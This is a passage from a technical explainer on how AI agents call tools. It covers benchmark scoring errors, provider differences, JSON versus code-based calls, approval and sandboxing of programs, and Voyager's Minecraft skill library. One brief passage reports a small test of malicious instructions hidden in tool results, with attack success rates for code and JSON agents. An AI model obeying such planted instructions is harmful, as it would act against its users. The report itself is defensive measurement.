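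*Forethought* (2026) lists three kinds of correct work that BFCL's multi-turn scoring rejects: a different route to the right result, a harmless formatting difference, and a preparatory step missing from the reference. It describes a review by three annotators that took about 89 hours. Vaghasiya's audit has the same numbers, so the two are probably the same review. *Forethought* doesn't claim that the annotators were independent of the team whose system was being tested. The audit also covered only one model per benchmark, and another model might trigger different errors.

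Answer keys have a further problem when the correct value is a list. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that BFCL's checker always treats the outer list in a key as a set of alternatives, without checking the schema. If `create_event` accepted several guests, the checker could treat the key `["c_017", "c_031"]` as Ana or Leo instead of both.

**The simulated customer** makes mistakes too. In the shop tasks, Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 40% of conversations and critical ones in 12%. In telephone support, where the customer's own skills limit what it can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. In the Japanese shop tasks, Yano and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol assign a cause to each of the 63 failures by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It attributed 36 to the customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the benchmark. If those labels are right, GLM-5.2's success rate rises from its official 81.6% to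 about 92% when the failures caused by the customer or the benchmark are excluded.

Changing the simulated customer can also shift every score. OpenRouter always uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, and its leading model on 20 November 2026 was GPT-5.1, with 80.0% on the airline tasks. Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored 79.5% there and 86.7% in the English test by Yano and colleagues. The gap between Qwen3.5's two scores may come from the customer, the service that ran the model or other settings, so scores from different sources are hard to compare.

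Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge are even less stable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one of these, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same agent and settings, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent and the judge can vary between runs, and the study didn't separate their effects.

### The same model from different providers

Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and each company's software affects the model's tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares two ways of running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model on the same 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 successful calls and no schema errors, while the first attempt with vLLM produced 218 successful calls.

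Most of the missing calls were lost because the server dropped a setting that makes the chat template end the prompt with the marker for the model's turn. Without that marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering it. The template also garbled empty messages, and the parser discarded calls whose ids had a slightly unusual format. After repairs, the server produced about 1,000 successful calls, but more than 300 others still failed validation. In some of these, the model called skills that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding.

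Moonshot later found large differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces tests for these providers, including checks on when the model makes a call and whether the arguments fit the schema.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared providers of open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. Prices were fairly uniform, but speed, context length and error handling varied more. A service that accepts the standard request format can still return an empty error message, so an agent can't tell what to correct. The study didn't measure accuracy.

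### One system in real homes

Most products call a model at several points, and some calls are harder than others. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested models separately at each point in Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system. They used the device lists of a real household and a real office, and ran nine models once on each of 280 cases. The table shows four of the models.

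| What the model does | Cases | Qwen3.5 4B | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the request into one of four types | 36 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Labels a request to manage the system | 28 | 92.9% | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Turns a request into device commands | 116 | 50.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| Plans an automation | 50 | 52.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
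| Writes the automation's code | 50 | 38.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

Gemma 4 26B, which ran on the researchers' own machine, scored within the margin of error of the two hosted Claude models on everything except writing code. But the test of device commands had too few cases to detect anything smaller than a large difference, and Sonnet 5 did better than Gemma in all five cases where their results differed.

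Of the 116 device-command requests, 39 named a device that the building didn't have, so the right answer was to do nothing. Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model, issued a command anyway for 87.2% of them. Qwen3.5 0.8B never did, but only because it returned an empty list for every request, including the 77 it should have carried out. Qwen3.5 4B returned an empty list for 56 of those 77. Across all the models, 53 of the 70 commands issued for missing devices named a different device that was in the building. Such a command is schema-valid and runs without an error, so a user who asked for the television might see a lamp turn off instead.

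The researchers then sent 46 requests to one running installation in three configurations. One researcher judged whether the right thing had happened, whether anything else had changed and whether the reply was true.

| Configuration | Direct commands | Automations | Cost of hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 at every point | 25 of 26 | 15 of 20 | $2.47 |
| Sonnet 5 for planning and code, local models elsewhere | 24 of 26 | 15 of 20 | $0.70 |
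| Local models at every point | 24 of 26 | 12 of 20 | $0 |

When direct commands moved from Sonnet 5 to a local model, one more request in 26 failed, about the four-point drop the separate tests predicted. An automation needs several steps to go right. Multiplying Sonnet 5's scores for sorting, planning and code gives 79%, close to the 75% it achieved. This match could be luck, because there were only 20 automations and the judge knew which configuration was running.

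Some failures came from outside the model. Two automations failed because the framework gave the code a new, empty record of sensor readings on every request, so their counts would have stayed at zero without any error being reported. The separate tests also missed some of the model's own mistakes. When the user asked for the lights to come on whenever the living-room door opened, Sonnet 5 immediately switched on every light in the house. The local models correctly replied that the house has no door sensor.

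## Is JSON the best form for a skill call?

JSON calls became standard because a harness can read and check them easily, but a model can also write a program that calls the typed skills as functions, or mark its choice in plain language for a parser to read. Developers can also rewrite an instruction skill as typed pseudocode, which changes what the model reads instead of what it writes. Programs use far fewer tokens than JSON calls on tasks with many calls, but save little or nothing on tasks with one or two. Recent models write programs about as accurately as JSON, or more accurately.

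### Moving three meetings

Suppose the user has half-hour meetings with Ana, Leo and Mia on Thursday 10 December and writes, "Move all three to Friday and tell each of them". The conversation already contains the ids of the events and contacts. The calendar library has no skill for moving an event, so the assistant has to find a free time, book it, cancel the old event and send a message. Here are the four JSON calls for Ana:

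```json
{"name": "find_free_slots", "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-11", "duration_minutes": 30, "attendee_id": "c_017"}}
{"name": "create_event", "arguments": {"title": "Meeting with Ana Ruiz", "date": "2026-12-11", "start_time": "10:00", "duration_minutes": 30, "attendee_id": "c_017"}}
{"name": "cancel_event", "arguments": {"event_id": "e_201"}}
{"name": "send_message", "arguments": {"recipient_id": "c_017", "text": "Our meeting has moved to Friday at 10:00."}}
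```

The model writes eight more calls like these for Leo and Mia. As a program, the whole task looks like this:

```python
meetings = [
    ("e_201", "c_017", "Meeting with Ana Ruiz"),
    ("e_202", "c_031", "Meeting with Leo"),
    ("e_203", "c_044", "Meeting with Mia"),
]
day = "2026-12-11"
for event_id, contact_id, title in meetings:
    slots = find_free_slots(date=day, duration_minutes=30, attendee_id=contact_id)
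    if not slots:
        print(title, "- no free time on Friday")
        continue
    create_event(title=title, date=day, start_time=slots[0],
                 duration_minutes=30, attendee_id=contact_id)
    cancel_event(event_id=event_id)
    send_message(recipient_id=contact_id,
                 text=f"Our meeting has moved to Friday at {slots[0]}.")
    print(title, "- moved to", slots[0])
```

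The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach, and the model sees only the printed lines.

In the plain-language form, the model marks each skill:

```text
search_contacts - NO
find_free_slots - YES
create_event - YES
cancel_event - YES
send_message - YES
```

These marks are right, but they don't specify which events to cancel, or that each chosen skill has to run three times.

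Typed pseudocode would be part of an instruction skill that the agent reads before it acts:

```text
move_meeting(event_id, title, attendee_id, new_date) -> new event id
  use when:  the user wants an existing meeting on another day
  result:    the old event is gone and the attendee has a message
  steps:     find_free_slots(date={new_date}, duration_minutes=30, attendee_id={attendee_id})
             create_event(title={title}, date={new_date}, start_time={slot},
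                          duration_minutes=30, attendee_id={attendee_id})
             cancel_event(event_id={event_id})
             send_message(recipient_id={attendee_id}, text={message with the new time})
```

Nothing executes this text. The agent still has to make the calls in JSON or write a program.

| Form | Model turns, including the final answer |
|---|---|
| JSON, one call per reply | 13 |
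| JSON, independent calls in the same reply | 4 |
| Program | 2 |
| YES or NO marks | 1 to choose the skills, then more to supply the arguments |
| Typed pseudocode | As for JSON or a program, plus 1 to open the skill |

The four-turn version makes three searches, then three bookings, then all the cancellations and messages, and then answers the user. All three searches may offer 10:00, so the model has to notice the clash. The program avoids the clash by booking Ana's meeting before it searches for Leo's.

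### From CodeAct to commercial products

In 2024 Xingyao Wang and colleagues published CodeAct, an agent that acts by writing Python. On tasks with several tools, its success rate was up to 20% higher than with JSON calls, and it took 30% fewer turns, according to the summary in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, applied the idea to MCP in September 2025. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai argue that models have been trained on code from millions of real projects but only on artificial examples of tool calls. Their software converts the schemas from MCP servers into a typed programming interface and gives the model one tool, which runs code. The code has no internet access. Each call goes back through the harness, which adds the access keys, so the code can't leak them. The post gives no measurements.

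Cloudflare later built an MCP server for its own services, which have more than 2,500 operations. Carey's *Code Mode*, a second post with that title, describes the server's two tools, one for searching the documentation with code and one for running code. By Cloudflare's count, the definitions of these tools take about 1,000 tokens, while a separate tool for each operation would take 1.17 million. That count leaves out the search results the model reads, and a library that large would need some kind of search anyway. Code mode is now the default on all of Cloudflare's portals, which put several MCP servers behind one address, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

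Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) gives an example of the other saving, on results. An agent must attach a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. With JSON calls, the model reads the whole transcript and writes it again as an argument, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program can pass the text from one function to the other without showing it to the model.

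Later that month Anthropic released programmatic tool calling. As Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains, Claude writes Python that runs in a container. When the program calls a skill, it pauses, and the API sends the harness an ordinary typed call. The harness runs the skill and returns the result to the program, which continues. Claude sees only the program's final output.

All the savings in this table are Anthropic's own figures.

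| Test | Tokens or cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks, 2025 | 37% fewer tokens | Not given |
| Web search benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
| Project management with 75 skills | 38% fewer billed input tokens | Unchanged |
| τ²-bench | 8% higher cost | Unchanged |

At launch Anthropic also reported that accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information. The τ²-bench result is the most useful for an ordinary assistant. Its customer-service agents make only one or two calls per turn, so setting up the container and writing a script add more work than they save. A single booking with Leo is this kind of task, especially if the user wants to choose from the free times.

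### Independent tests of code

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, by a team at the consulting firm PwC, compares code with JSON on 309 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of 14 models, but its average accuracy was slightly lower (77.0% against 78.6%) because three older OpenAI models did very badly with it. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%. These models wrote the characters `\n` instead of a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed. The mistake shows that code calls still rely on JSON, since the program usually reaches the harness as a text argument inside a tool call. Newer models avoid the mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8% with code, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 84.5% to 86.1%.

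The difference was larger when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 could write up to 70 JSON calls in one reply without leaving any out, but it failed every time at 100. Its programs made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 either way. Below about 26 calls, JSON used fewer tokens because the instructions for writing programs add a fixed number of tokens. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 tokens and code used 3,535. Each function in these tests only returned its own arguments, so the comparison leaves out the tokens that code saves by keeping large results out of the model's context.

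In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) measured that saving on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 12 MCP servers and 42 skills. Rai fixed the main analysis in advance. The agent that made JSON calls saw every schema, while the agent that wrote code searched for the skills it needed. In a further test, Rai removed the descriptions of what each skill returns.

| Model | Solved with JSON | Solved with code | Solved with code, return formats removed | Tokens per task, JSON | Tokens per task, code |
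|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Gemma's gain in solved tasks is small enough to be chance, but the gains for Qwen and Nemotron are not. Some of the token saving comes from not loading 42 schemas. To separate this from the effect of using code, Rai had a small model pick a few skills for each task and gave the same short list to the code and JSON agents. Qwen still did better with code, solving 98.3% of tasks against 82.4% with JSON, and used 5,703 tokens instead of 15,099. Code also led for the other two models, but those results are less certain because all 119 tasks came from 21 templates.

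The return formats matter because the model has to write code that uses results it hasn't seen yet. In the calendar program, `slots[0]` works only if `find_free_slots` returns a plain list of times. If it returns an object with the list inside, the program crashes. With JSON calls, the model reads each result before it writes the next call, so an unexpected format does less harm. Without the formats, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with JSON. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand, so the test doesn't show how well the formats declared by real servers would work.

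*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) tests the same choice on robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra, comparing an agent that writes code with one that calls tools directly. It reports a 14% higher success rate with code and 65% fewer tokens. In 96 cases only the code agent succeeded, and in 36 only the direct agent did. In 52 of the 96, the direct agent had run out of model calls, so a larger allowance might have narrowed the gap. In about a quarter of the 96, the code agent had only started a learned movement program that happened to work that time. On the simplest tasks, the code agent cost $0.96 per attempt and the direct agent $0.94. In some cases the code agent used raw camera data to calculate positions that none of its tools could return. An agent limited to a fixed list of calls can't improvise like this, which makes it less capable but easier to predict.

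### A YES or NO for each skill

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) has the model choose skills in plain text instead of JSON. The prompt describes each skill in ordinary sentences. The model first writes a short thought about which skills are relevant, then lists every skill with YES or NO beside it. A parser finds the YES lines by matching text, the harness runs those skills, and another model call writes the reply.

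The team tested ten models as a customer-service agent with seven skills and as a mental-health support agent with eight. A model passed only if it chose exactly the right set of skills. The average pass rate rose from 69.1% with the models' built-in JSON calls to 87.5% with the marks. GPT-5 improved from 86% to 92% and Kimi K2 from 40% to 90%. Total tokens fell by 31%, although the models wrote 38% more tokens because they had to list every skill. The method also worked for DeepSeek R1, which had no built-in tool calling and scored 94%.

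No skill in the study took any parameters, and each test was a single message. The results therefore show whether a model calls a skill and which one it names, but not whether it fills in parameter values correctly, where many of the calendar assistant's errors would occur. The 6,400 trials used only 32 different user messages.

Plain language may not account for the whole gain, because the method also moves the choice into a separate model call, asks the model to think first and requires a decision on every skill. A JSON format could do all of that too. Some of Kimi K2's gain may have come from how its host handled JSON calls. The researchers ran the open models through an outside provider, and vLLM's repairs, described earlier, showed that a faulty template and parser can lose most of Kimi K2's JSON calls. GPT-5 gained the least, so newer models with more training in tool calls may gain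 little.

### Rewriting instructions as typed pseudocode

Instruction skills are written in prose, which often mixes what a skill achieves with the exact commands it needs. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caused errors in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. An agent would read a skill and write "put the mug in the cabinet" when the game accepted only "move the mug to the cabinet". The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent opened the same skill again.

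Their system converts a library of 500 instruction skills in several steps. A program splits the files into sections and groups the ones that seem to describe the same procedure. A language model drafts a typed contract for each group, stating when to use the procedure, its inputs and outputs, and what must be true before and after. The program then checks four things:

- that the contract's wording matches the original sections;
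- that those sections mention each required input;
- that the contract can replace them without breaking the file;
- that any attached scripts contain no dangerous commands.

Of 149 groups, 49 passed. The system writes these contracts into the skills, along with the exact commands they stand for. The whole conversion cost about $1.30.

The researchers ran GPT-4o-mini three times on each of 134 games. It won 82 of the 402 attempts with the rewritten library and 47 with the original prose, which it retrieved through Graph of Skills. It also used 23% fewer input tokens with the rewritten library. To find out which part of the rewrite helped, they changed only the text the agent received after a search and ran the 134 games once per version.

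| Text the agent received | Games won out of 134 |
|---|---|
| Contract and exact commands | 30 |
| Exact commands without the contract | 25 |
| Original prose, cut to the same length | 18 |
| Original prose | 16 |
| Contract without the exact commands | 13 |

The contract alone did no better than prose because it listed a procedure's inputs but not the words the game accepts. A JSON schema for a typed skill already contains both, since its parameter names are the ones the program accepts. So the result supports adding exact commands to instruction skills more than it supports using types.

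The gain may also shrink with stronger models, since GPT-5.2-Codex completed nearly all its household tasks with ordinary prose in the SkillDAG experiments. On ten SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5-Codex solved three with the rewritten skills, two with Graph of Skills and four with the whole original library available. Ten tasks are too few to rank the three setups, but the rewritten skills used 43% fewer input tokens than Graph of Skills.

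### Checking and approving a program

With JSON calls, a harness can validate each call, log it and ask the user to approve it before it runs. The user can see "cancel event `e_201`" and refuse. A program is harder to check in advance, because the arguments don't exist until it runs. Someone who approves the calendar program has agreed to `slots[0]`, which might turn out to be 07:00. A model making JSON calls would read the slots and could ask whether 07:00 is too early.

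The commercial versions recover part of this control. Each skill call inside a program still reaches the harness as a typed call with its own arguments, so the harness can log, validate or block it. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* tells developers to check arguments and permissions every time, and lets an MCP skill pause the program until the user approves. Anthropic's version stops waiting for a result after about four minutes, so a program that needs the user's permission may time out if the user is away. Anthropic's strict mode also doesn't work for calls from code.

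A program can also fail halfway. If the calendar program moves Ana's meeting and then crashes on Leo's, the model has to work out what has already happened. Running the whole program again would book a second meeting with Ana. OpenAI recommends designing skills so that a repeated call does no harm. `create_event` could do this by accepting a unique id with each request and ignoring any request whose id it has seen before.

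The sandbox also adds work, because the developer has to limit and monitor unreviewed code. Rai cites a study by Felendler and colleagues that found code execution saved tokens and time but gave attackers more ways to attack. In Rai's own small test with malicious instructions hidden in results, attacks succeeded in 9.3% of runs with code and 14.8% with JSON, a difference that could be due to chance.

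OpenAI's default is to use programs for gathering and filtering data and direct calls for anything that changes data or needs approval. For the three meetings, the program would only look up free times, and the model would then book, cancel and send messages in JSON. That takes four turns, the same as JSON with grouped calls, so the program saves almost nothing. But to find a common hour for forty people, a program could compare all their calendars and return a few times, leaving only the booking and the messages as direct calls.

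An agent can also save a working program as a skill. Anthropic suggests storing it as a function with a SKILL.md file beside it, so the calendar assistant could save its loop as `move_meeting`. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, was saving its own programs as skills in 2023.

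## How did Voyager build its own skill library?

Voyager plays Minecraft by having GPT-4 write a program for each task, and it keeps the programs that work so that later ones can call them. Minecraft is a block-world game with no fixed goal. Players gather materials and craft them into tools, and better tools let them gather rarer materials. The main sequence of tools, called the tech tree, runs from wood to stone, iron and diamond. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that climbs this tree without training the model. The agent uses GPT-4 for the hard work, through ordinary text prompts, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 for small writing jobs.

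### One skill, from task to storage

Suppose Voyager has a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and five cobblestones. The details are invented, but the steps follow the published algorithm.

In Voyager's automatic curriculum, GPT-4 first proposes a task. The prompt states an overall aim, to discover as many diverse things as possible, and lists the agent's inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures. GPT-3.5 adds questions and answers about the game. The task should be new but not too hard, and follow a short form such as "Craft [quantity] [item]", for example "Craft 1 furnace". The prompt rules out building and planting tasks because the later check uses only text about the agent's state and couldn't confirm them.

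Voyager then looks for skills that might help. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion, such as that a furnace takes eight cobblestones. Voyager converts this text, along with any feedback from the game, into an embedding and fetches the five stored skills with the most similar descriptions, which might include `mineCobblestone`. In a test on 309 samples, the right skill was among the five 96.5% of the time and came first 80.2% of the time.

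GPT-4 reads the code of those five skills, writes a plan and then writes a JavaScript function, `craftFurnace`. If the first version tried to craft the furnace immediately, the game would return a message that it can't make one because it needs three more cobblestones. The second version would then call `mineCobblestone` first. If the code is faulty, the JavaScript interpreter returns an error instead. In one published case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which Minecraft doesn't have, and switched to a wooden axe after reading the error.

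After each run, Voyager uses GPT-4 as a critic, with a separate prompt containing the task and the agent's state. GPT-4 answers whether the task succeeded and, if not, what to do next. Here the inventory now includes a furnace, so the program passes. If four versions fail, Voyager records the task as failed and moves on, though it may try again later.

GPT-3.5 then describes the finished program in at most six sentences, and Voyager stores the program under the embedding of that description. From then on, `craftFurnace` is a learned skill that other programs can call. One of the skills published with the paper does so. Shortened, it looks like this:

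```javascript
async function smeltFiveRawIron(bot) {
  if (!hasFurnace(bot)) {
    await craftFurnace(bot);                     // learned earlier
  }
  const spot = await findSuitablePosition(bot);  // helper stored with this skill
  await placeItem(bot, "furnace", spot);         // written by the researchers
  await smeltItem(bot, "raw_iron", "coal", 5);   // written by the researchers
}
```

### The typed library underneath

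The last two calls in that program are to functions the researchers wrote by hand. These functions work like the typed skills in the calendar library.

| Hand-written function | Parameters |
|---|---|
| `exploreUntil` | direction, time limit, stopping condition |
| `mineBlock` | block, count |
| `craftItem` | item, count |
| `placeItem` | item, position |
| `smeltItem` | item, fuel, count |
| `killMob` | creature, time limit |
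| `getItemFromChest`, `depositItemIntoChest` | position of the chest, items |

GPT-4 can also call functions from Mineflayer, an existing programming interface for Minecraft, to walk, eat, fish or sleep. Mineflayer's functions are fixed, so the skills Voyager learns can only combine actions that Mineflayer already allows.

Voyager's learned skills take only `bot`, the object that controls the character, so the model has no other parameters to fill in. The prompt requires this even though it also instructs the model to write generic, reusable functions. The quantity therefore ends up inside the code and often in the name, as in `smeltFiveRawIron` or `catchFiveFishSafely`. Under the same rule, the calendar assistant would need one skill for booking half an hour with Ana and another for half an hour with Leo. Once the model has chosen a skill, it has no arguments to get wrong, but a slightly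 different task needs another skill.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) described an older version of this idea in reinforcement learning, called options. An option is a reusable course of action with a set of situations in which it can start, a rule for acting and a condition for stopping. *Muscle Memory for Agents* (2026) cites a recent classification of agents' skills that uses nearly the same three parts. `smeltFiveRawIron` has no explicit starting condition. It makes a furnace if one is missing but never checks for iron or coal.

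### Exploration and tools

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier agents that also used GPT-4. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on its own mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. Each agent played three times, for up to 160 prompting iterations (rounds of writing or revising a program). The table gives the average number of different items each agent obtained and the average iteration in which it first made each kind of tool.

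| Agent | Items | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 3 | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | 5 | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 19 | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | not listed | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 63 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents and reached more kinds of terrain.

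Voyager's lead over the three other agents is large, but the comparison favours it. The other agents were designed for text tasks, and the researchers had to adapt them to the game. Those agents were told only to explore the world and get as many items as possible, while Voyager received a new, manageable task each time. The paper's largest speed-up, making a wooden tool 15.3 times faster, is also imprecise because it compares Voyager's 6 rounds with AutoGPT's 92, which had a standard deviation of 72 over three runs.

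### Taking the library to a new world

Wang and colleagues tested whether the library was useful elsewhere by emptying the agent's inventory, creating a new world and setting four tasks Voyager had not seen. GPT-4 split each task into steps for both Voyager and AutoGPT. Each cell shows how many of three attempts succeeded within 50 rounds, then the average number of rounds the successful attempts took.

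| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1, in 39 | 1, in 30 | 0 | 2, in 30 |
| Voyager without its library | 2, in 36 | 3, in 30 | 3, in 27 | 3, in 26 |
| Voyager | 3, in 19 | 3, in 18 | 3, in 21 | 3, in 18 |

ReAct and Reflexion completed none of the tasks. AutoGPT had no successes without the library and four in twelve attempts with it, so the stored programs are useful even to an agent that didn't write them. But Voyager succeeded in eleven of twelve attempts without the library. The rest of the system, including the check on each program, therefore accounts for most of its lead over AutoGPT, while the library mainly makes it faster, saving between a fifth and a half of the rounds, depending on the task.

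### Removing one part at a time

The researchers also removed or replaced single parts of Voyager and counted the items it found in open exploration.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random tasks in place of the curriculum | 93% fewer items |
| No self-check | 73% fewer items |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs | GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many items |
| No skill library | Progress levelled off in the later stages |
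| A hand-written list of tasks ending with a diamond | Fewer items |
| No messages from the game, or no error messages | Fewer items |

The random curriculum drew its tasks from 101 items that Voyager had obtained in other runs, so a compass could come up before the agent had a pickaxe. The 93% drop shows that task order matters a great deal, but almost any sensible order would beat a random one. The hand-written list was better ordered, but it was designed for getting one diamond rather than collecting a variety of items.

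Without the self-check, the agent spent four rounds on every task, even when the first program had worked, so 160 rounds allowed only 40 tasks. Some of the 73% loss must therefore come from wasted rounds, and the experiment doesn't show how much comes from building on failed programs.

Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly without the library. Iron tools took 29 rounds without it and 21 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Only one of the three runs with the library produced a diamond tool, so the claim that the library is needed for diamond tools depends on a single success. The new-world test is stronger evidence for the library, because all four tasks took fewer rounds with it.

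### In what sense Voyager learns

Wang and colleagues call Voyager a lifelong learning agent. GPT-4's weights never change, so everything Voyager retains is in the stored programs and in its lists of completed and failed tasks. Storing programs is a real form of learning, because the new-world test shows that they remain useful. It is harder to tell how much of Voyager's Minecraft knowledge comes from playing and how much comes from GPT-4's training.

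In its discussion of Voyager, *Lomekwi* (2026) points out that GPT-4 had read about Minecraft in training. Wang and colleagues treat a Minecraft wiki as optional because even GPT-3.5 understands the game well. Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, tested agents without this advantage by changing some of Minecraft's crafting rules so that online information no longer matched the game. The other agents in their comparison got no further than raw iron within the step limit, while their own agent, ADAM, obtained diamonds. ADAM runs an action with a chosen inventory, removes one item at a time and records whether the action still works. This reveals the true recipes, but it requires control over the starting inventory, which an ordinary player doesn't have.

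A model with more gaps in its knowledge also needs more help. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested how well two models diagnose failed Minecraft programs. Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model, sometimes wrote that raw iron doesn't exist in the game. When the tool was too weak for the ore, a short note on which pickaxe mines what raised Qwen's share of correct diagnoses from 67% to 100%. The same note raised GPT-5-mini's share by only two points.

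Voyager's environment also provides unusual help with mistakes, which a calendar assistant would not get after booking the wrong day. The researchers wrote their functions to report what was missing, so the model can often see from a failed attempt what to fix. If the character dies, it revives nearby with its inventory intact.

Voyager's self-check can miss a success or accept a failure. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider, which makes Voyager repeat a task it has already done. A false success is worse because it puts a faulty program in the library. One example in the critic's prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie, so an agent still carrying flesh from an earlier fight might pass without fighting.

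Wang and colleagues list several other limits. GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5, and they found no cheaper model that wrote good enough code. The agent sometimes got stuck on a skill. The curriculum occasionally included tasks involving items that aren't in Minecraft, such as a copper sword. The generated programs sometimes used cobblestone as fuel or called functions that didn't exist. Voyager also had no vision, and it built a house and a portal only when people judged its work or broke the building into steps. The researchers add that a version for physical robots would need safety constraints.

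### Voyager with newer models

*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which can read images. Shi and colleagues reran Voyager's published code with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The table shows the average round in which each version first made a tool, counting only the runs that succeeded. Smyth and Suglia counted only pickaxes and stopped each run after 30 rounds.

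| Model in Voyager | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 6 (3 of 3 runs) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| GPT-4o | 11 (3 of 3) | 19 (3 of 3) | 25 (2 of 3) | not tested |
| GPT-4o with screenshots | 9 (3 of 3) | 19 (3 of 3) | 27 (2 of 3) | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 (6 of 6) | 13 (6 of 6) | 34 (6 of 6) | 99 (2 of 6) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9 (6 of 6) | 24 (6 of 6) | 60 (4 of 6) | 94 (1 of 6) |

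None of the newer models clearly beat the original, and most attempts still didn't reach diamond. Smyth and Suglia suspect that Voyager's prompts suited GPT-4 better than GPT-4o. None of these runs used a leading model of 2026, so they don't show how well Voyager's design could perform with one.

VoyagerVision adds screenshots to Voyager, which made building possible but didn't help the agent get tools faster. Its prompts encourage construction, and its critic judges the result from an image. In a test with ten attempts at each of five structures, it completed 18 of 50, including seven poles but only one portal. It succeeded twice as often in flat worlds as in natural ones. The critic reported 20 successes, but a manual check found that two, both pyramids, were false. When the agent chose its own tasks, it built an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds.

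### A library that only grows

Voyager adds skills but doesn't later repair or merge them. Shi and colleagues built a competing system that does both. When a task fails, a language model traces the fault through the chain of programs that called one another and edits the ones responsible. The system also merges overlapping skills. For example, it can turn separate skills for mining oak and birch logs into wrappers around `mineLogs(type, num)`, which adds the parameters that Voyager's learned skills lack.

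This system made a diamond tool in all six runs with each model, after an average of 35 rounds with GPT-5-mini and 49 with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Without the repair step, it reached diamond in none of its three runs, so repair seems to matter more here than how the system stores its skills.

Shi and colleagues also retested Voyager on tasks it had already mastered and found that its success fell quickly as it learned new ones. That conflicts with the original claim that a growing library reduces forgetting. The old programs don't change, so one possible cause is that newer, similar skills keep the right one out of the five that Voyager retrieves. They didn't test this explanation, and all of these comparisons come from the team behind the competing system.

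Another response is to write the library by hand. The 2026 survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes Odyssey, a Minecraft agent with 40 basic skills and 183 combined ones, some of them carried over from Voyager. Without that library, a model with 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write working programs for exploration. Choosing a good skill seems to be much easier for a small model than writing one.

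Voyager's least favourable result comes from Crafter, a simpler survival game inspired by Minecraft. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Voyager on 200 games with GPT-5.4-mini. Its libraries ended with 1,077 functions on average, and one contained 212 near-copies of a function for collecting a single log. The researchers then tested a library of 909 skills on 30 new games. The agent unlocked 15.3% of the game's achievements with the whole library, compared with 17.3% with only the basic actions. When it was shown only the newest skills, in sets ranging from 50 to 800, it unlocked between 12.4% and 17.4%, with no steady trend, so the number of skills was not the only problem.

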